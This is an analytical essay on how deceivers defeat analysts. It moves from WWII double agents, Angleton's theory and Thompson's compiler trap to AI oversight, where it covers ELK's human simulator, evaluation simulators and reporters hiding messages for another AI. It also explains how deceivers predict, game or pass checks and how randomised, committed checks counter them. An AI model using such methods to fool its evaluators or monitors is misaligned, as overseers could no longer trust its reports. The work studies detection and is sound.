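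A comparison with the Mediterranean helps to separate the effects of British control from those of the German analysts' self-deception. The Germans had the same habits and incentives there, but some of their agents remained free and kept reporting whatever they saw or heard. Daniel and colleagues say that this made British deception more difficult, less precise and less predictable than in England. Even so, a few free agents were evidently not enough to stop it from working. In 1943 the British floated a corpse ashore with false plans for an attack on Sardinia, and Hitler changed his orders after seeing the intelligence report.

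The British already had extensive control of the agents in England in 1943, but their deception failed that year. Its story clashed with what the Germans believed about Allied strength. British control worked much better in 1944, when it supported the Germans' existing belief that Calais was a likely target.

A better German analyst would have trusted the agents less, but she wouldn't necessarily have found the truth. With few photographs and no agent in England free of British control, she might have become unsure whether Patton's army existed, and she would have had trouble finding a way to check. A commander who is unsure may still leave divisions at Calais.

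The British were fooled too. For several years they believed radio messages from Allied agents in Holland whom the Abwehr controlled, even though British officers were playing the same trick on Germany. One captured operator, Hubert Lauwers, left out the security check that was supposed to prove he was free, and London carried on anyway.

It is harder to say how much all this contributed to victory. Roger Hesketh, who worked on Fortitude and later wrote its history, recalled Aesop's fly, which sat on a chariot's axle and took credit for the dust. The Germans might have kept troops at Calais even without the deception. There is much stronger evidence that the British controlled the agents and that the Germans didn't find out in time.

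### Angleton's loop

James Angleton, chief of CIA counterintelligence until his dismissal in December 1974, turned this kind of arrangement into a general theory. Epstein interviewed him over the following decade and calls the result "the theory of perfect deception". Its main component is what Angleton called the loop. The deceiver sends false information to the target's intelligence service through double agents, false defectors or scenes staged for satellites. The deceiver then uses a mole or a microphone among the people who evaluate the reports to learn how the target received it.

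Angleton compared the deceiver to an unfaithful wife who has bribed her husband's psychiatrist. The psychiatrist tells her which of her stories her husband doubts, so she drops them, and which he believes, so she adds to them. Her account comes to fit whatever her husband is inclined to believe.

The wife can wait until her husband has a doubt and then deal with it, much as Bostrom's simulator goes back and reruns a scene. Hearing about his doubts can replace some of the foresight she would otherwise need to keep her cover fully consistent. This fails if a doubt leads to a decisive check before she hears of it, or if he has stopped confiding in the psychiatrist.

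Epstein describes a case in which the deceiver controlled both the sources and the officer who handled them. Heinz Felfe, a West German counterintelligence officer, secretly worked for the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. The KGB let him catch six East German agents, who all agreed to work for him as doubles but were still working for the KGB. His superiors thought they had a talented spy-catcher and six new sources, and they promoted him. By the late 1950s he could tell the KGB how Western services were interpreting the false reports it was sending them through refugees.

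*Strategic Denial and Deception* (Godson and Wirtz, 2000) also lists channels and feedback among the components of successful deception, together with a coherent plan and an understanding of the target's outlook. Angleton's claim was stronger, but even he did not think the loop was enough. He thought the target's leaders must also want to accept what they hear and be so confident in their own intelligence service that they won't consider that they might be deceived.

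A cover story can succeed without fooling its target if the target finds it convenient. Godson and Wirtz give an example from the 1920s, when Allied inspectors were checking whether Germany had disarmed. When they finished, a British naval inspector, Commander Fanshawe, told his German counterpart, "Not one word you uttered was true". He then thanked him for putting things so cleverly that the inspectors had been able to believe him.

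Angleton's own career shows the danger of taking the theory too far. After a KGB defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, told him that Soviet officials had discussed staging splits between communist countries, Angleton suspected that the quarrel between China and the Soviet Union was a sham. American intercepts showed the two countries sharing intelligence to help North Vietnam, and he reasoned that if they co-operated there, they could elsewhere. Even after Chinese and Soviet troops fought on the Ussuri River, he kept looking for evidence that Golitsyn was right.

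An analyst who thinks a deceiver could fake any evidence as easily as it could arise naturally won't be misled by false evidence, but she can't learn from true evidence either. Angleton, who thought the Sino-Soviet split was staged, should have treated the border fighting as strong evidence against his view, because countries staging a quarrel don't normally have their armies kill each other's soldiers.

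### The Cuban double agents

On 6 June 1987, Major Florentino Aspillaga of Cuban intelligence took an embassy car in Czechoslovakia, drove to Vienna and gave himself up to American diplomats. The newspaper columnists Anderson and Van Atta reported in *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War* that he told the CIA nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the early 1960s had been working for Fidel Castro. Some had been loyal to Castro from the start, and others had changed sides later.

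*Castro's Secrets* (Coffey, 2012), a review of a book by the former CIA officer Brian Latell, puts the number of double agents at more than four dozen. Cuban officers also looked for people the CIA might want to recruit and reached them first. Latell told MercoPress (2012) that Castro ran the doubles personally and preferred them young, impressionable and without a university education. The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* reports a wider claim by Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA chief historian, that there were nearly 100 fake recruits across Cuba, East Germany and the Soviet Union.

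The case supports Angleton on controlled channels. It also suggests that a deceiver can get useful feedback without a mole at the target's headquarters, because an agent the CIA trusts can ask it questions. According to Coffey, one double agent who was supposed to murder Castro in 1963 demanded proof that senior Americans supported the plot. The CIA sent Desmond FitzGerald, who ran its Cuban operations, to meet him. Cuba later had a spy in the Pentagon's intelligence agency, Ana Montes, but she started work there in 1985, more than twenty years after the deception began.

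There are signs of Angleton's last condition too. According to Epstein, Heuer argued at a conference in September 1985 that the CIA understood the KGB better than any other American agency did because it had debriefed more than a hundred Soviet-bloc double agents and defectors. Epstein took this as a denial that the KGB could dupe the CIA. Heuer was talking about the KGB rather than the Cuban service, but Aspillaga brought his news about Cuba less than two years later.

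Aspillaga finally exposed the doubles after he crossed the border and Cuba could no longer control what he revealed. No check by a CIA analyst had led to him. He knew about the deception because he had helped to run it, and he said he had taken part in at least 55 operations against the CIA. An operation that needs dozens of agents also needs officers to manage them, and any of those officers may lose faith and defect. A deceiver able to do all the work alone would have no officers to defect, so past exposures of this kind are little guide to how anyone would catch such a deceiver.

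Once Aspillaga arrived, the CIA still had to decide whether to believe him. A former American counterintelligence official warned in the *Miami Herald* that Aspillaga might himself be misleading the CIA, and compared him to Golitsyn. The worry was reasonable, because if the CIA's agents in Cuba were genuine, a false defector could destroy the whole network by persuading the CIA to drop it.

But Aspillaga supplied names and dates, and Anderson and Van Atta say these convinced their CIA sources. The names should have carried weight, because if Cuban intelligence had sent him with a list of the CIA's agents, it must have known who they were and left them free. Such agents would be of little use to the CIA even if they were loyal to it. The CIA could therefore learn something from the list about the central question, whether its network was safe, without first deciding whose side Aspillaga was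 on.

Cuba then supplied evidence of its own. Time magazine reported that Cuban television had shown a documentary over six weeks in which double agents came forward to expose alleged American spies. Coffey says the broadcasts included film of CIA officers and of the places where they left material for their agents. *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that American officials dismissed the programmes as an attempt to endanger diplomats and distract attention from Cuba's troubles. Cuba clearly had reasons to exaggerate, and the claim that it had fooled the CIA for twenty years flattered its intelligence service. The film was better evidence than that claim, because the CIA could compare it with its own records of where its officers had been.

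### A program inside a virtual machine

Computing offers cleaner cases, because a deceiver can control everything a program observes. A virtual machine is a computer imitated in software. A program inside it has what appear to be its own processor, memory, disk and clock, but another program, the monitor, controls its access to the real hardware. Security researchers use virtual machines to study hostile software safely. The people who write hostile software often make it test for a virtual machine first, so that it does nothing harmful while being studied. Here the researcher is the deceiver, and the analyst is the person who wrote the hostile program, which makes checks on their behalf.

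*Compatibility Is Not Transparency* (Garfinkel et al., 2007) argues that building a virtual machine nobody could distinguish from real hardware is infeasible. Makers of virtual machines want ordinary programs to run correctly, and ordinary programs don't check for small differences. A program that does check may find that an instruction behaves slightly differently than on a real chip, or that something else is using part of the processor's fast memory. Timing differences are especially hard to remove, because the software that runs the virtual machine takes time to do its work.

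Suppose an operation takes one microsecond on real hardware and eleven when the monitor has to step in. The program performs it a million times, which takes one second on a real machine and eleven in the virtual one. The researcher can hide the delay by making the virtual clock advance by only one second, provided the program has no other clock.

If the program contacts a distant computer before and after the test, that computer will measure about eleven seconds between the two messages. The monitor can delay messages, but it can't make the second one leave before the work is finished. It also can't forge the distant computer's replies if they carry a digital signature that it can't reproduce. Network delays change the measurement by only a fraction of a second, which is too little to hide ten seconds.

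An outside clock is of limited use if the deceiver can change the analyst's memory of the reading. The monitor controls the program's memory, so it could in principle change a recorded "eleven" to a "one" after the measurement, as Bostrom's simulator edits a brain. The distant computer should therefore also judge the result.

Garfinkel's conclusion is about feasibility, and two changes would weaken it. First, the researcher can cut the program off from the outside world. He can then slow its clock as much as he likes, because the program has no outside clock to compare it with. Second, he can imitate a machine much slower than his own. A modern laptop can reproduce a home computer of the early 1980s tick by tick with time to spare. The timing problem is worst when a deceiver imitates hardware about as fast as his own, and much of it goes away when the imitated hardware is far slower.

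Even when a program correctly detects that it is running on a virtual machine, this is weak evidence that a researcher is watching, because many companies run their ordinary work on virtual machines.

### The compromised compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a different kind of control in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the binary code that a computer runs. An auditor checking whether a program is safe will usually read the source code, but Thompson showed how the program could contain a trap that doesn't appear there.

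The attacker changes the compiler so that, whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password of his own. This change is visible in the compiler's source, so he adds a second one that makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it translates a compiler. He builds this altered compiler once and then restores the original source.

From then on, the auditor can read the source of both the password program and the compiler and find nothing wrong. If she is thorough, she will replace the compiler binary with a new one built from the source she has just read. But she has to build it with the old compiler, which puts the trap back.

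The trap is in the binary, where an analyst with a trustworthy tool could look for it. But if she builds her inspection tool with the same compiler, the attacker may have rigged the compiler to make the tool hide the trap. To do this he has to anticipate each tool, which is a real limitation for a human programmer. A far more capable attacker might write a compiler that could recognise a new inspection tool from what it does, even one written after he set the trap.

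David A. Wheeler's answer, which he set out in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), is to bring in a second compiler from somewhere else. The test has three steps:

1. Use the second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source. This gives a new compiler. Its binary code will look different from the suspect's, much as two translators word the same book differently, but it should do the same job because it comes from the same source.
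2. Use the new compiler to translate that source again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler is clean, it should be identical to the result of the second step, because both come from the same source, translated by compilers that do the same job. If the suspect contains Thompson's trap and the second compiler does not, the result will lack the trap and the two files will differ.

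For the comparison to work, a compiler must always produce the same output from the same source, and the suspect compiler must reproduce itself exactly when it compiles its own source. Otherwise, something as harmless as a date stamp can cause a mismatch. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source, so the auditor still has to check the source itself for malicious code.

The second compiler can be slow, and it can even contain a trap of its own, so long as that trap doesn't affect this test. Because the attacker didn't prepare this compiler, making his own trap cleverer won't help him unless he can also tamper with the second compiler or the computer that makes the comparison.

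### What one independent channel is worth

Jones's Lemma is the maxim that a target is more likely to believe a deceiver who controls more of the channels. This makes sense if the target counts each channel as separate confirmation. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of five agents had a 90 per cent chance of confirming that Patton's army existed if it did, and a 9 per cent chance if it didn't. Each confirmation would have a likelihood ratio of 10. If the agents were independent, five confirmations would multiply the odds that the army existed by 100,000.

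Now suppose that, if the army is fictitious, there is a 50 per cent chance that its inventor controls all five agents and has them confirm it. Five confirmations will then arrive at least half the time when there is no army, so together they can at most double the odds that it exists. With the same chance of full control, five hundred agents could do no better. In general, if *q* is the probability that one deceiver controls all the channels when the cover is false, agreement between the channels can't multiply the odds that the cover is true by more than 1/*q*. For an invented army, *q* should be fairly high, even if common control seems unlikely in ordinary life, because anyone who goes to that much trouble will want to control what the enemy's agents say about it.

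Suppose a free observer then reports that Patton's camps are empty. He would report this 90 per cent of the time if there were no army and 5 per cent of the time if there were one, so his report multiplies the odds that the army exists by 1/18. An analyst who started with even odds and counted the five agents as independent would still put those odds at more than 5,000 to 1, and would probably decide that the observer went to the wrong camp. An analyst who allowed for common control would put them at 1 to 9 at most, or a 10 per cent chance that the army exists.

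The value of an independent channel depends on what the analyst believes about the others. German intelligence wanted one source to confirm another, as a good service should, but the Allied deceivers supplied the second source themselves. A planner at Allied headquarters wrote in September 1944 that the enemy would react only to information that at least one other source confirmed.

To find out whether two channels are separate, the analyst has to trace each one back and look for a point where one deceiver could have reached both. A newspaper story and an agent's report may come from the same press officer, and two compilers with different names may both descend from a third. Godson and Wirtz point out that tourism, business travel and the internet have given deceivers many more ways to deliver false information, and information often looks more credible when it seems to arrive by accident.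 A hundred such sources may all trace back to one deceiver.

A deceiver can also discredit a channel he doesn't control. In August 1943 two of the captured agents in Holland escaped and set out for Britain with the truth about the radios. The Germans used one of those radios to tell London that the two men had gone over to the Gestapo. When they reached Britain, the British locked them up.

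## What changes when the deceiver can predict the analyst's checks?

A deceiver who can't control what the analyst sees may still know which checks she will make. If he does, his cover only has to pass those checks, and he can leave the rest of it unfinished. The cover still differs from the real thing, as Whaley's rules require, but not in any place she examines.

### Matching the checks instead of the world

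The survey *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) cites Volkswagen's emissions fraud as an example of cheating an evaluator. Volkswagen programmed its engines to cut their emissions only while regulators were testing them, so its cars could pass without being clean the rest of the time.

The dummy airfield in the east also becomes easier to fake. Suppose the deceiver learns the analyst's routine. Her aircraft photographs the field at eleven each morning, her agent listens at the gate for ten minutes on Tuesdays and Fridays, and her receivers tune in to the control tower from six to eight each evening. Instead of keeping the field looking and sounding right for all 168 hours of the week, the deceiver needs canvas aircraft in place for a few minutes each morning, twenty minutes of engine noise a week, and fourteen hours of radio traffic a week. One borrowed fighter can make the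 noise, and he can skip the petrol deliveries because the analyst isn't counting lorries.

A deceiver who can predict the analyst's checks needs to know less about airfields and more about the analyst. If her agent can't tell one engine from another, any loud engine will do. If she wrongly believes that such squadrons fly only in the morning, he should run the engine then, because a realistic afternoon flight would make her suspicious.

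The deceiver needs evidence to predict the analyst's checks. The British in 1944 got theirs by reading German messages, but a much better reasoner might infer a good deal from less evidence. For example, an analyst who asks about engine noise has probably found someone to listen for it.

### Answers invented on demand

Some checks are questions put to the deceiver or to people who work for him. He doesn't have to predict these, because he or they can make up an answer when asked. Suppose the agent asks the landlord of the village pub, who works for the deceiver, for the name of the squadron's cook. The cover story doesn't include a cook yet, so the landlord makes up the name Mrs Pritchard, which then becomes part of the story.

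A child can cheat at Twenty Questions in the same way, by never choosing an object. As long as at least one object fits all his answers so far, nobody can prove that he didn't have it in mind from the start. If he starts with a list of a million objects and always gives the answer that fits more of those remaining, at least two will still fit after nineteen yes-or-no questions.

This saves the deceiver a lot of work. A complete model of the squadron might contain 2,000 facts, but if the analyst asks sixty questions, he has to invent only about sixty facts, plus any others they depend on. He can also adapt each answer to what she seems to suspect at the time.

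When the deceiver invents answers on demand, each answer rules out others, and a careless one can produce a set of answers that no squadron could fit. Almost any name will do for the cook, but an answer about flying hours has to agree with earlier answers about petrol, pilots and weather, so the deceiver may have to search for one that works. A more capable deceiver will search better, but he will have more trouble if the analyst's agents question the landlord and the baker at the same moment, because two people who can't confer will probably name different cooks. To prevent that, he must settle the name beforehand, which requires predicting the question. Inventing answers also won't help him if the analyst takes a photograph without warning.

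### The human simulator

The clearest formal version of the argument comes from AI research. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) look for a way to make an AI system report what it has worked out about the world when people can't check the answer themselves. Their main example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond, a camera and many security devices.

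An AI system runs the devices because using them well is too complicated for people. One part of it, the *predictor*, uses the video so far and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system looks for actions that lead to videos they would approve of.

Some of those actions might interfere with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken it, and people would approve of the video. But to predict what the camera would show, the predictor must somehow have accounted for the interference. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

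The obvious way to train a reporter is to ask it about simple cases, where people are sure of the truth, and adjust it until its answers match theirs. The trainers hope that it will then also be right in complicated cases. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and gives that as its answer.

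In simple cases the person watching is right, so the two reporters agree. They disagree when a thief has left a perfect picture in front of the camera, because the direct translator reports that the object is gone and the human simulator reports that it is still there. Ten thousand correct answers about simple cases don't favor either reporter, since both would have given the same answers. If the people marking the answers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator will do better in training, because it copies the mistakes.

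A human simulator isn't necessarily a deceiver, because it may not be trying to make anyone believe something false. But it achieves what a deceiver wants. Its answers pass every test the evaluator can score, because it predicts what she would conclude and gives that as its answer.

### Attempts to tell the two reporters apart

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter and a breaker looks for a plausible situation in which that method would fail. The breaker needs only one such situation to win, so a win shows that the method isn't guaranteed to work but doesn't show that it would usually fail.

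In one of the builder's proposals, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then tells the truth about what happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that people could think of. The operator uses number 9, and an observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 notices nothing. A reporter that imitates this observer will get the answer wrong, and training will correct it. But training might teach it to imitate an observer patient enough to check all hundred. That reporter would get every training case right and still fail to report an attack based on physics that no human understands.

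Another idea is to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator must model everything the person uses to reach a judgement, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours. But the model of the person stays the same size however large the predictor becomes, whereas the dictionary may keep growing. Honesty is normally easier than lying, but when the truth is very hard to translate, saying what the listener expects may take less effort.

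The builder also tries checking the reporter's answers for consistency. The trainers could compare two cases with nearly identical actions and videos, where the tampering is visible in only one. A human simulator would report tampering only in that case, and the difference might expose it, because it treats each case separately and does nothing to keep its answers consistent. If the trainers compare cases at random, a bad reporter has to prepare for an enormous number of possible comparisons, and answering honestly might become the easiest way to pass.

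The breaker replies that a bad reporter could learn to play what Christiano and colleagues call the "look consistent game", giving answers that satisfy whatever comparisons people can make. They suspect that a winning strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to establish the truth. They also think the strategy might be easy, since its difficulty depends mostly on the people doing the checking. But they describe the argument as "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might give honest reporters a large advantage. Of all their counterexamples, this one leaves the most room for Jones's approach of making more and better checks.

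The Alignment Research Center then held a contest for new ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) describe a weakness in the human simulator that several contestants tried to use. If two situations produce the same video, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen, the human simulator must give the same answers in both. The trainers could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's calculations even when the video doesn't change. But a bad reporter could use those calculations as a source of random numbers to pick any possible world that fits the video, then describe that world in convincing detail, much as the landlord described Mrs Pritchard.

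Some contestants proposed rewarding answers that a second AI system finds useful. A bad reporter could exploit this by inventing answers to questions that people can't check and hiding information for the second system in them. Requiring the answers to be consistent with each other makes this much harder, but the reporter could still invent details that have no connection to its other answers, such as events on the dark side of the moon. It could even invent an answer about whether anyone has tampered with the camera, if the video doesn't settle the question.

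In Sam Marks's entry, a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the second, a quarter on the third, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of video, so a viewer can't see it happen. A direct translator gives much the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, whereas a human simulator's answer changes from "missing" for the first nine to "safe" for the tenth. To penalise such jumps, though, trainers need to know which situations are close to each other, and the Alignment Research Center found no measure of closeness that works for every predictor.

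### Later proofs and proposals

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call the bad outcome an *evaluation simulator*, since the evaluator needn't be human, and prove two main results about it. Both results concern "robustly capable" systems, which earn the best possible score under the training rules even when circumstances change.

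If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that a system can learn, every robustly capable system will be an evaluation simulator, because the only way to get the best score is to give the evaluator's answer, mistakes included. Random mistakes are less harmful because a system can't predict them, so answering honestly may still score best.

If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. Suppose an engineer marks code as correct or incorrect and is always right about the code in the training set. A system could learn to judge whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer will say. Both policies get perfect scores until the code contains a fault too subtle for her to notice.

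Friedl and colleagues claim only that training "may" produce an evaluation simulator, and they don't say how likely that is. A method that usually produced an honest system would be consistent with their theorem. The theorem also applies only to training methods that don't favor one system over another when both perform equally well. It wouldn't cover a method that examined a system's internal workings and favored some kinds of workings over others.

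In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Adam Karvonen and colleagues train language models to explain what is happening inside other models. If the explanations are accurate, they give an analyst evidence that doesn't depend on the system's own answers. Also in 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would answer questions without acting as an agent. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to the Scientist AI, so removing a system's own aims does not by itself prevent it from becoming an evaluation simulator.

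*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality and tells it how good the current one is. Users later ask the model for the answers that an ideal evaluator would reward. The method depends on the model learning how answers should change as evaluators improve, and extending that pattern to an evaluator who can't be fooled. But if training included no such evaluator, the model could equally well have learned to satisfy evaluators who are very good but can still be fooled. The theorem rules out a guarantee for any method that relies on answers alone, though this one could still make honest answers more likely.

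### Selection without foresight

A system can also learn to pass checks without a model of the person who makes them. Park and colleagues discuss consistency checks as a way to detect deception, but warn that training a system against such checks could accidentally make it a more competent and consistent liar. They do not measure this risk.

An example with invented figures shows how this could happen. Suppose there are 1,000 systems, of which 900 are honest, 90 are clumsy deceivers and 10 are consistent deceivers. Honest systems and consistent deceivers each pass a check 99 per cent of the time, while clumsy deceivers pass 10 per cent of the time. The developers discard every system that fails.

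| | Honest | Clumsy deceivers | Consistent deceivers | Deceivers as share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 900 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| After one round | 891 | 9 | 10 | 2.1% |
| After two rounds | 882 | 1 | 10 | 1.2% |

The checks have removed almost nine-tenths of the deceivers. But nearly all of those that remain pass as often as honest systems do, so further rounds will hardly reduce their share. An analyst who expects the third round to be as useful as the first will be too confident.

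Training the systems that fail can be worse than discarding them, because it can turn them into consistent deceivers. Suppose the developers train the 90 clumsy deceivers until they all pass, and half become honest while the other half become consistent. There are now 55 consistent deceivers, where discarding the 90 would have left 10. If a system's contradictions are easier to fix than its dishonesty, the number will be higher.

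Park and colleagues report a real case of this kind of selection, though it didn't involve consistent stories. In an experiment on simulated evolution, a researcher wanted to remove agents that reproduced too quickly, so he measured their reproduction rate in a test environment and eliminated the fast ones. The surviving agents reproduced slowly during the test and quickly the rest of the time. They didn't need to understand the researcher, because he had removed every variant that behaved otherwise.

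### When the deceiver knows the analyst's method

A deceiver who can predict individual checks might also know the analyst's whole method for drawing conclusions. In *Analytic Abduction*, Pareschi (2026) proposes such a method for people and AI systems investigating cyber attacks together. He remarks in passing that "no inferential framework can fully neutralize an adversary modeling the framework itself". He gives no proof and cites no source for this, but his method illustrates the problem.

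Pareschi's method scores competing explanations of an attack. In his worked example, analysts may accept an explanation only if it scores at least 0.75 and beats any incompatible rival by at least 0.10. Cybercrime scores 0.83, a patient intelligence operation by a state scores 0.81, and a state pretending to be criminals scores 0.80, so the analysts suspend judgement. An attacker who knew these rules could plant evidence to keep the scores close and the analysts undecided, or to strengthen a false explanation until it led by at least 0.10. Pareschi describes both tactics and considers the second more dangerous, because the analysts then act confidently on a conclusion the attacker has prepared.

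A general argument supports his remark. Any useful method must accept a true account when the evidence for it is good enough. If a deceiver knows what evidence is enough and can supply all of it, the method will accept his false account too. An analyst could avoid this by rejecting every account, but then, like Angleton, she would learn nothing from true evidence.

The argument depends on the deceiver's ability to supply the evidence, and knowing the method doesn't give him that ability. Wheeler published his test for compromised compilers, but reading it doesn't give an attacker control of the second compiler. The word "fully" also limits Pareschi's claim, so a method that caught ninety-nine deceivers out of a hundred would not contradict him.

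Predicting the analyst works best when her checks are few, stable and known. Volkswagen's engineers could write software to recognise the official test because the procedure was standard. Researchers later measured exhaust fumes on ordinary roads, where the software didn't detect a test, and their results helped expose the fraud. Even a few unforeseen checks can be dangerous to a deceiver. If he foresees 95 per cent of the analyst's checks, and half of the rest reveal a flaw, his chance of getting through a hundred independent checks is 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8 per cent. His chances are better if her checks aren't independent, since someone who understands her habits may foresee nearly all of them.

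The deceiver's model of the analyst also has to be right in unusual cases. He learns how she thinks mainly by watching her handle ordinary evidence, and he may never have seen her discover that a squadron has two different cooks. The British misjudged what German intelligence would believe in 1943, even with decrypts to help them. Friedl and colleagues' theorems assume a system that performs optimally however circumstances change. A real human simulator would learn from a limited number of judgements, so in the unusual cases where the evaluator's beliefs differ from the truth, it might misjudge her and give an answer that is neither true nor convincing.

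Finally, an answer that satisfies today's analyst may not satisfy a later one with better tools. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which was inferred before it was observed. By the end of August 1846, astronomers had calculated its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. If an evaluation simulator had been asked then where the planet was, it would have given the calculated position, and an astronomer marking the answer would have accepted it. In September, Johann Galle found Neptune with a telescope, about one degree from that position. To be safe against such checks, a deceiver has to allow for instruments that don't exist yet, and the surest way to do that is to make his answers match the world. But he doesn't always need his cover to last that long. The threat to Calais had to stay believable for only a few weeks after the Normandy landings.

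## Can an analyst make checks that a more capable mind cannot predict?

An analyst can choose her checks at random, which makes them harder to predict than the emissions test that Volkswagen cheated. If she rolls a fair die to pick one of six checks, a deceiver can guess her choice only one time in six on average, however well he knows her.

### What a random draw hides

To predict an event, a deceiver has to know something that it depends on. He can work out that the analyst's agent will stand at the airfield gate next Tuesday because the agent has stood there on the last twelve Tuesdays. A fair draw depends on nothing he knows. If D is everything the deceiver knows and s is one of the samples the analyst might draw, then

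p(s | D) = p(s)

A better reasoner gets more out of D, but in this case D holds nothing to get.

Many apparently random choices don't meet this standard. A computer usually produces "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting number, called the seed, and anyone who learns the seed can repeat the calculation. The way a die is thrown determines how it lands, so a good enough observer might work out the result while the die was still in the air, but would then have only about half a second to adjust the cover. Radioactive decay is a safer source, since physicists know of no way to predict when a particular atom will decay.

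Game theorists have studied this use of chance since the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys models in which an inspector can make only a few inspections and the other side has a reason to break the rules. In a simple case, an inspector can visit a factory on one day of the working week, and the owner is determined to dump waste in the river once that week. If she always comes on Wednesday, he dumps on Thursday. If she draws the day by lot, she catches him one time in five whichever day he picks, and no amount of thought will improve his chances. Waiting for her visit and dumping the day after doesn't help, because that plan fails if the draw chose Friday, which also happens one time in five.

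Avenhaus and colleagues also consider an inspector who publicly commits to a strategy. Say that dumping saves the owner £1,000 if he isn't caught and costs him £9,000 in fines if he is. If there is a 20 per cent chance that she inspects on the day he dumps, he loses £1,000 on average by dumping, so he is better off obeying the law. She can publish the 20 per cent figure, and it may help her if he reads it. Pareschi's worry about an adversary who models the analyst's method has less force here, since the owner can know everything about her method except the result of the random draw.

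### Twenty contradictions in a thousand records

Imagine that the dummy airfield's paperwork runs to 1,000 records and that 20 of them contain a contradiction, such as a pilot who is on leave and in the air on the same afternoon. The analyst has time to read 50 records and chooses them by a fair draw. She misses all 20 contradictions only if every flawed record is among the 950 she leaves unread, and the chance of that is

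(950/1000) × (949/999) × … × (931/981) ≈ 0.355

Her chance of finding at least one is therefore about 65 per cent.

If the deceiver sees her list in advance, her chance of finding a bad record falls to zero, because he can correct any bad records on it before she arrives. On average, the list will include just one of his 20. If the draw stays secret, he has to correct all 20 to be safe. That is a serious burden for a clerk with a typewriter, but a deceiver who can correct all 20 as easily as one will do so, and her chance will again be zero.

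The sample also becomes less useful as the deceiver becomes more careful.

| Contradictory records among the 1,000 | Chance of finding one by reading 50 | Records she must read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65% | 138 |
| 5 | 23% | 450 |
| 1 | 5% | 950 |
| 0 | 0% | No number is enough |

These figures apply only if she can see each contradiction within a single record. If the leave book and the flying log are separate records, she has to draw both to see a contradiction between them. The chance that a sample of 50 includes a particular pair is about 1 in 400, and with 20 such pairs her chance of catching at least one is about 5 per cent. She would do better to draw dates at random and read all the airfield's records from each one.

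A secret random draw hides which records the analyst will read, but not the fact that she will read records and look for contradictions. She can only draw from the options she has listed, and a more capable mind may be able to list them better than she can. To overcome this limit, she has to make it harder for the deceiver to prepare for the whole list, or add something to it that he hasn't thought of.

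### Committing before the draw

The landlord of the village pub could invent Mrs Pritchard, the squadron's cook, because nobody had asked him for a staff list beforehand. An analyst can prevent this by getting the details in writing before anyone knows which of them she will check, so that they can't be changed to fit her questions.

The deceiver can commit to the details at that stage without showing them to her, by leaving them in a sealed envelope with someone they both trust. For computer files, he can give her a cryptographic hash of each one, a short string calculated from its contents. For a good hash, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that produces the same string. After the draw he hands over the files she has chosen, and she checks that they match what he committed to. Computer scientists have used a similar combination of commitment and private randomness to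 build proofs in which a weak checker tests the claims of a much stronger party.

This makes more work for the deceiver, because he can no longer invent only the facts the analyst asks about. He needs a complete model of the squadron before her first question. He also loses most of the benefit of feedback, since he can't revise an answer when he learns that she doubts it. But a deceiver who can easily build such a model will accept these disadvantages.

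The deceiver may also commit himself to as little as possible. He can say that the squadron keeps poor records, as some real squadrons do. The analyst then has to judge how likely a real squadron is to have no list of cooks, which again means comparing probabilities. She can reduce the problem by asking every squadron for the same list in the same form, but the deceiver then learns which subjects interest her.

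### Asking people separately

In an old classroom story, four students miss an examination and blame a flat tyre. The teacher lets them sit it the next day in separate rooms, and the last question is "Which tyre?" If each student guesses at random, the chance that all four agree is 1 in 64. The question can expose even clever liars, because they lack a piece of information that honest students would share.

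Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) tested a version of the teacher's method in *Outsmarting the Liars*. Some pairs of people had lunch together in a restaurant, and others only pretended they had. An interviewer saw each person alone and began with questions liars would expect, such as what they had done there. Later questions were about space and time, such as where the nearest diners sat in relation to the front door. Each person also drew the layout of the restaurant.

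The liars' answers matched each other less well than the truth-tellers' did, but only on the unexpected questions. By comparing the answers, Vrij and colleagues could classify up to 80 per cent of people correctly. According to a law firm's blog (Bennett & Bennett, 2009), they identified 80 per cent of liars and 60 per cent of truth-tellers from answers about space, and 75 per cent of liars and 80 per cent of truth-tellers from drawings.

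The same blog quotes the paper as saying that an earlier experiment with pairs found liars *more* consistent than truth-tellers, probably because the liars had rehearsed. An analyst who treats agreement as a sign of honesty could therefore do worse than chance if the liars foresee her questions.

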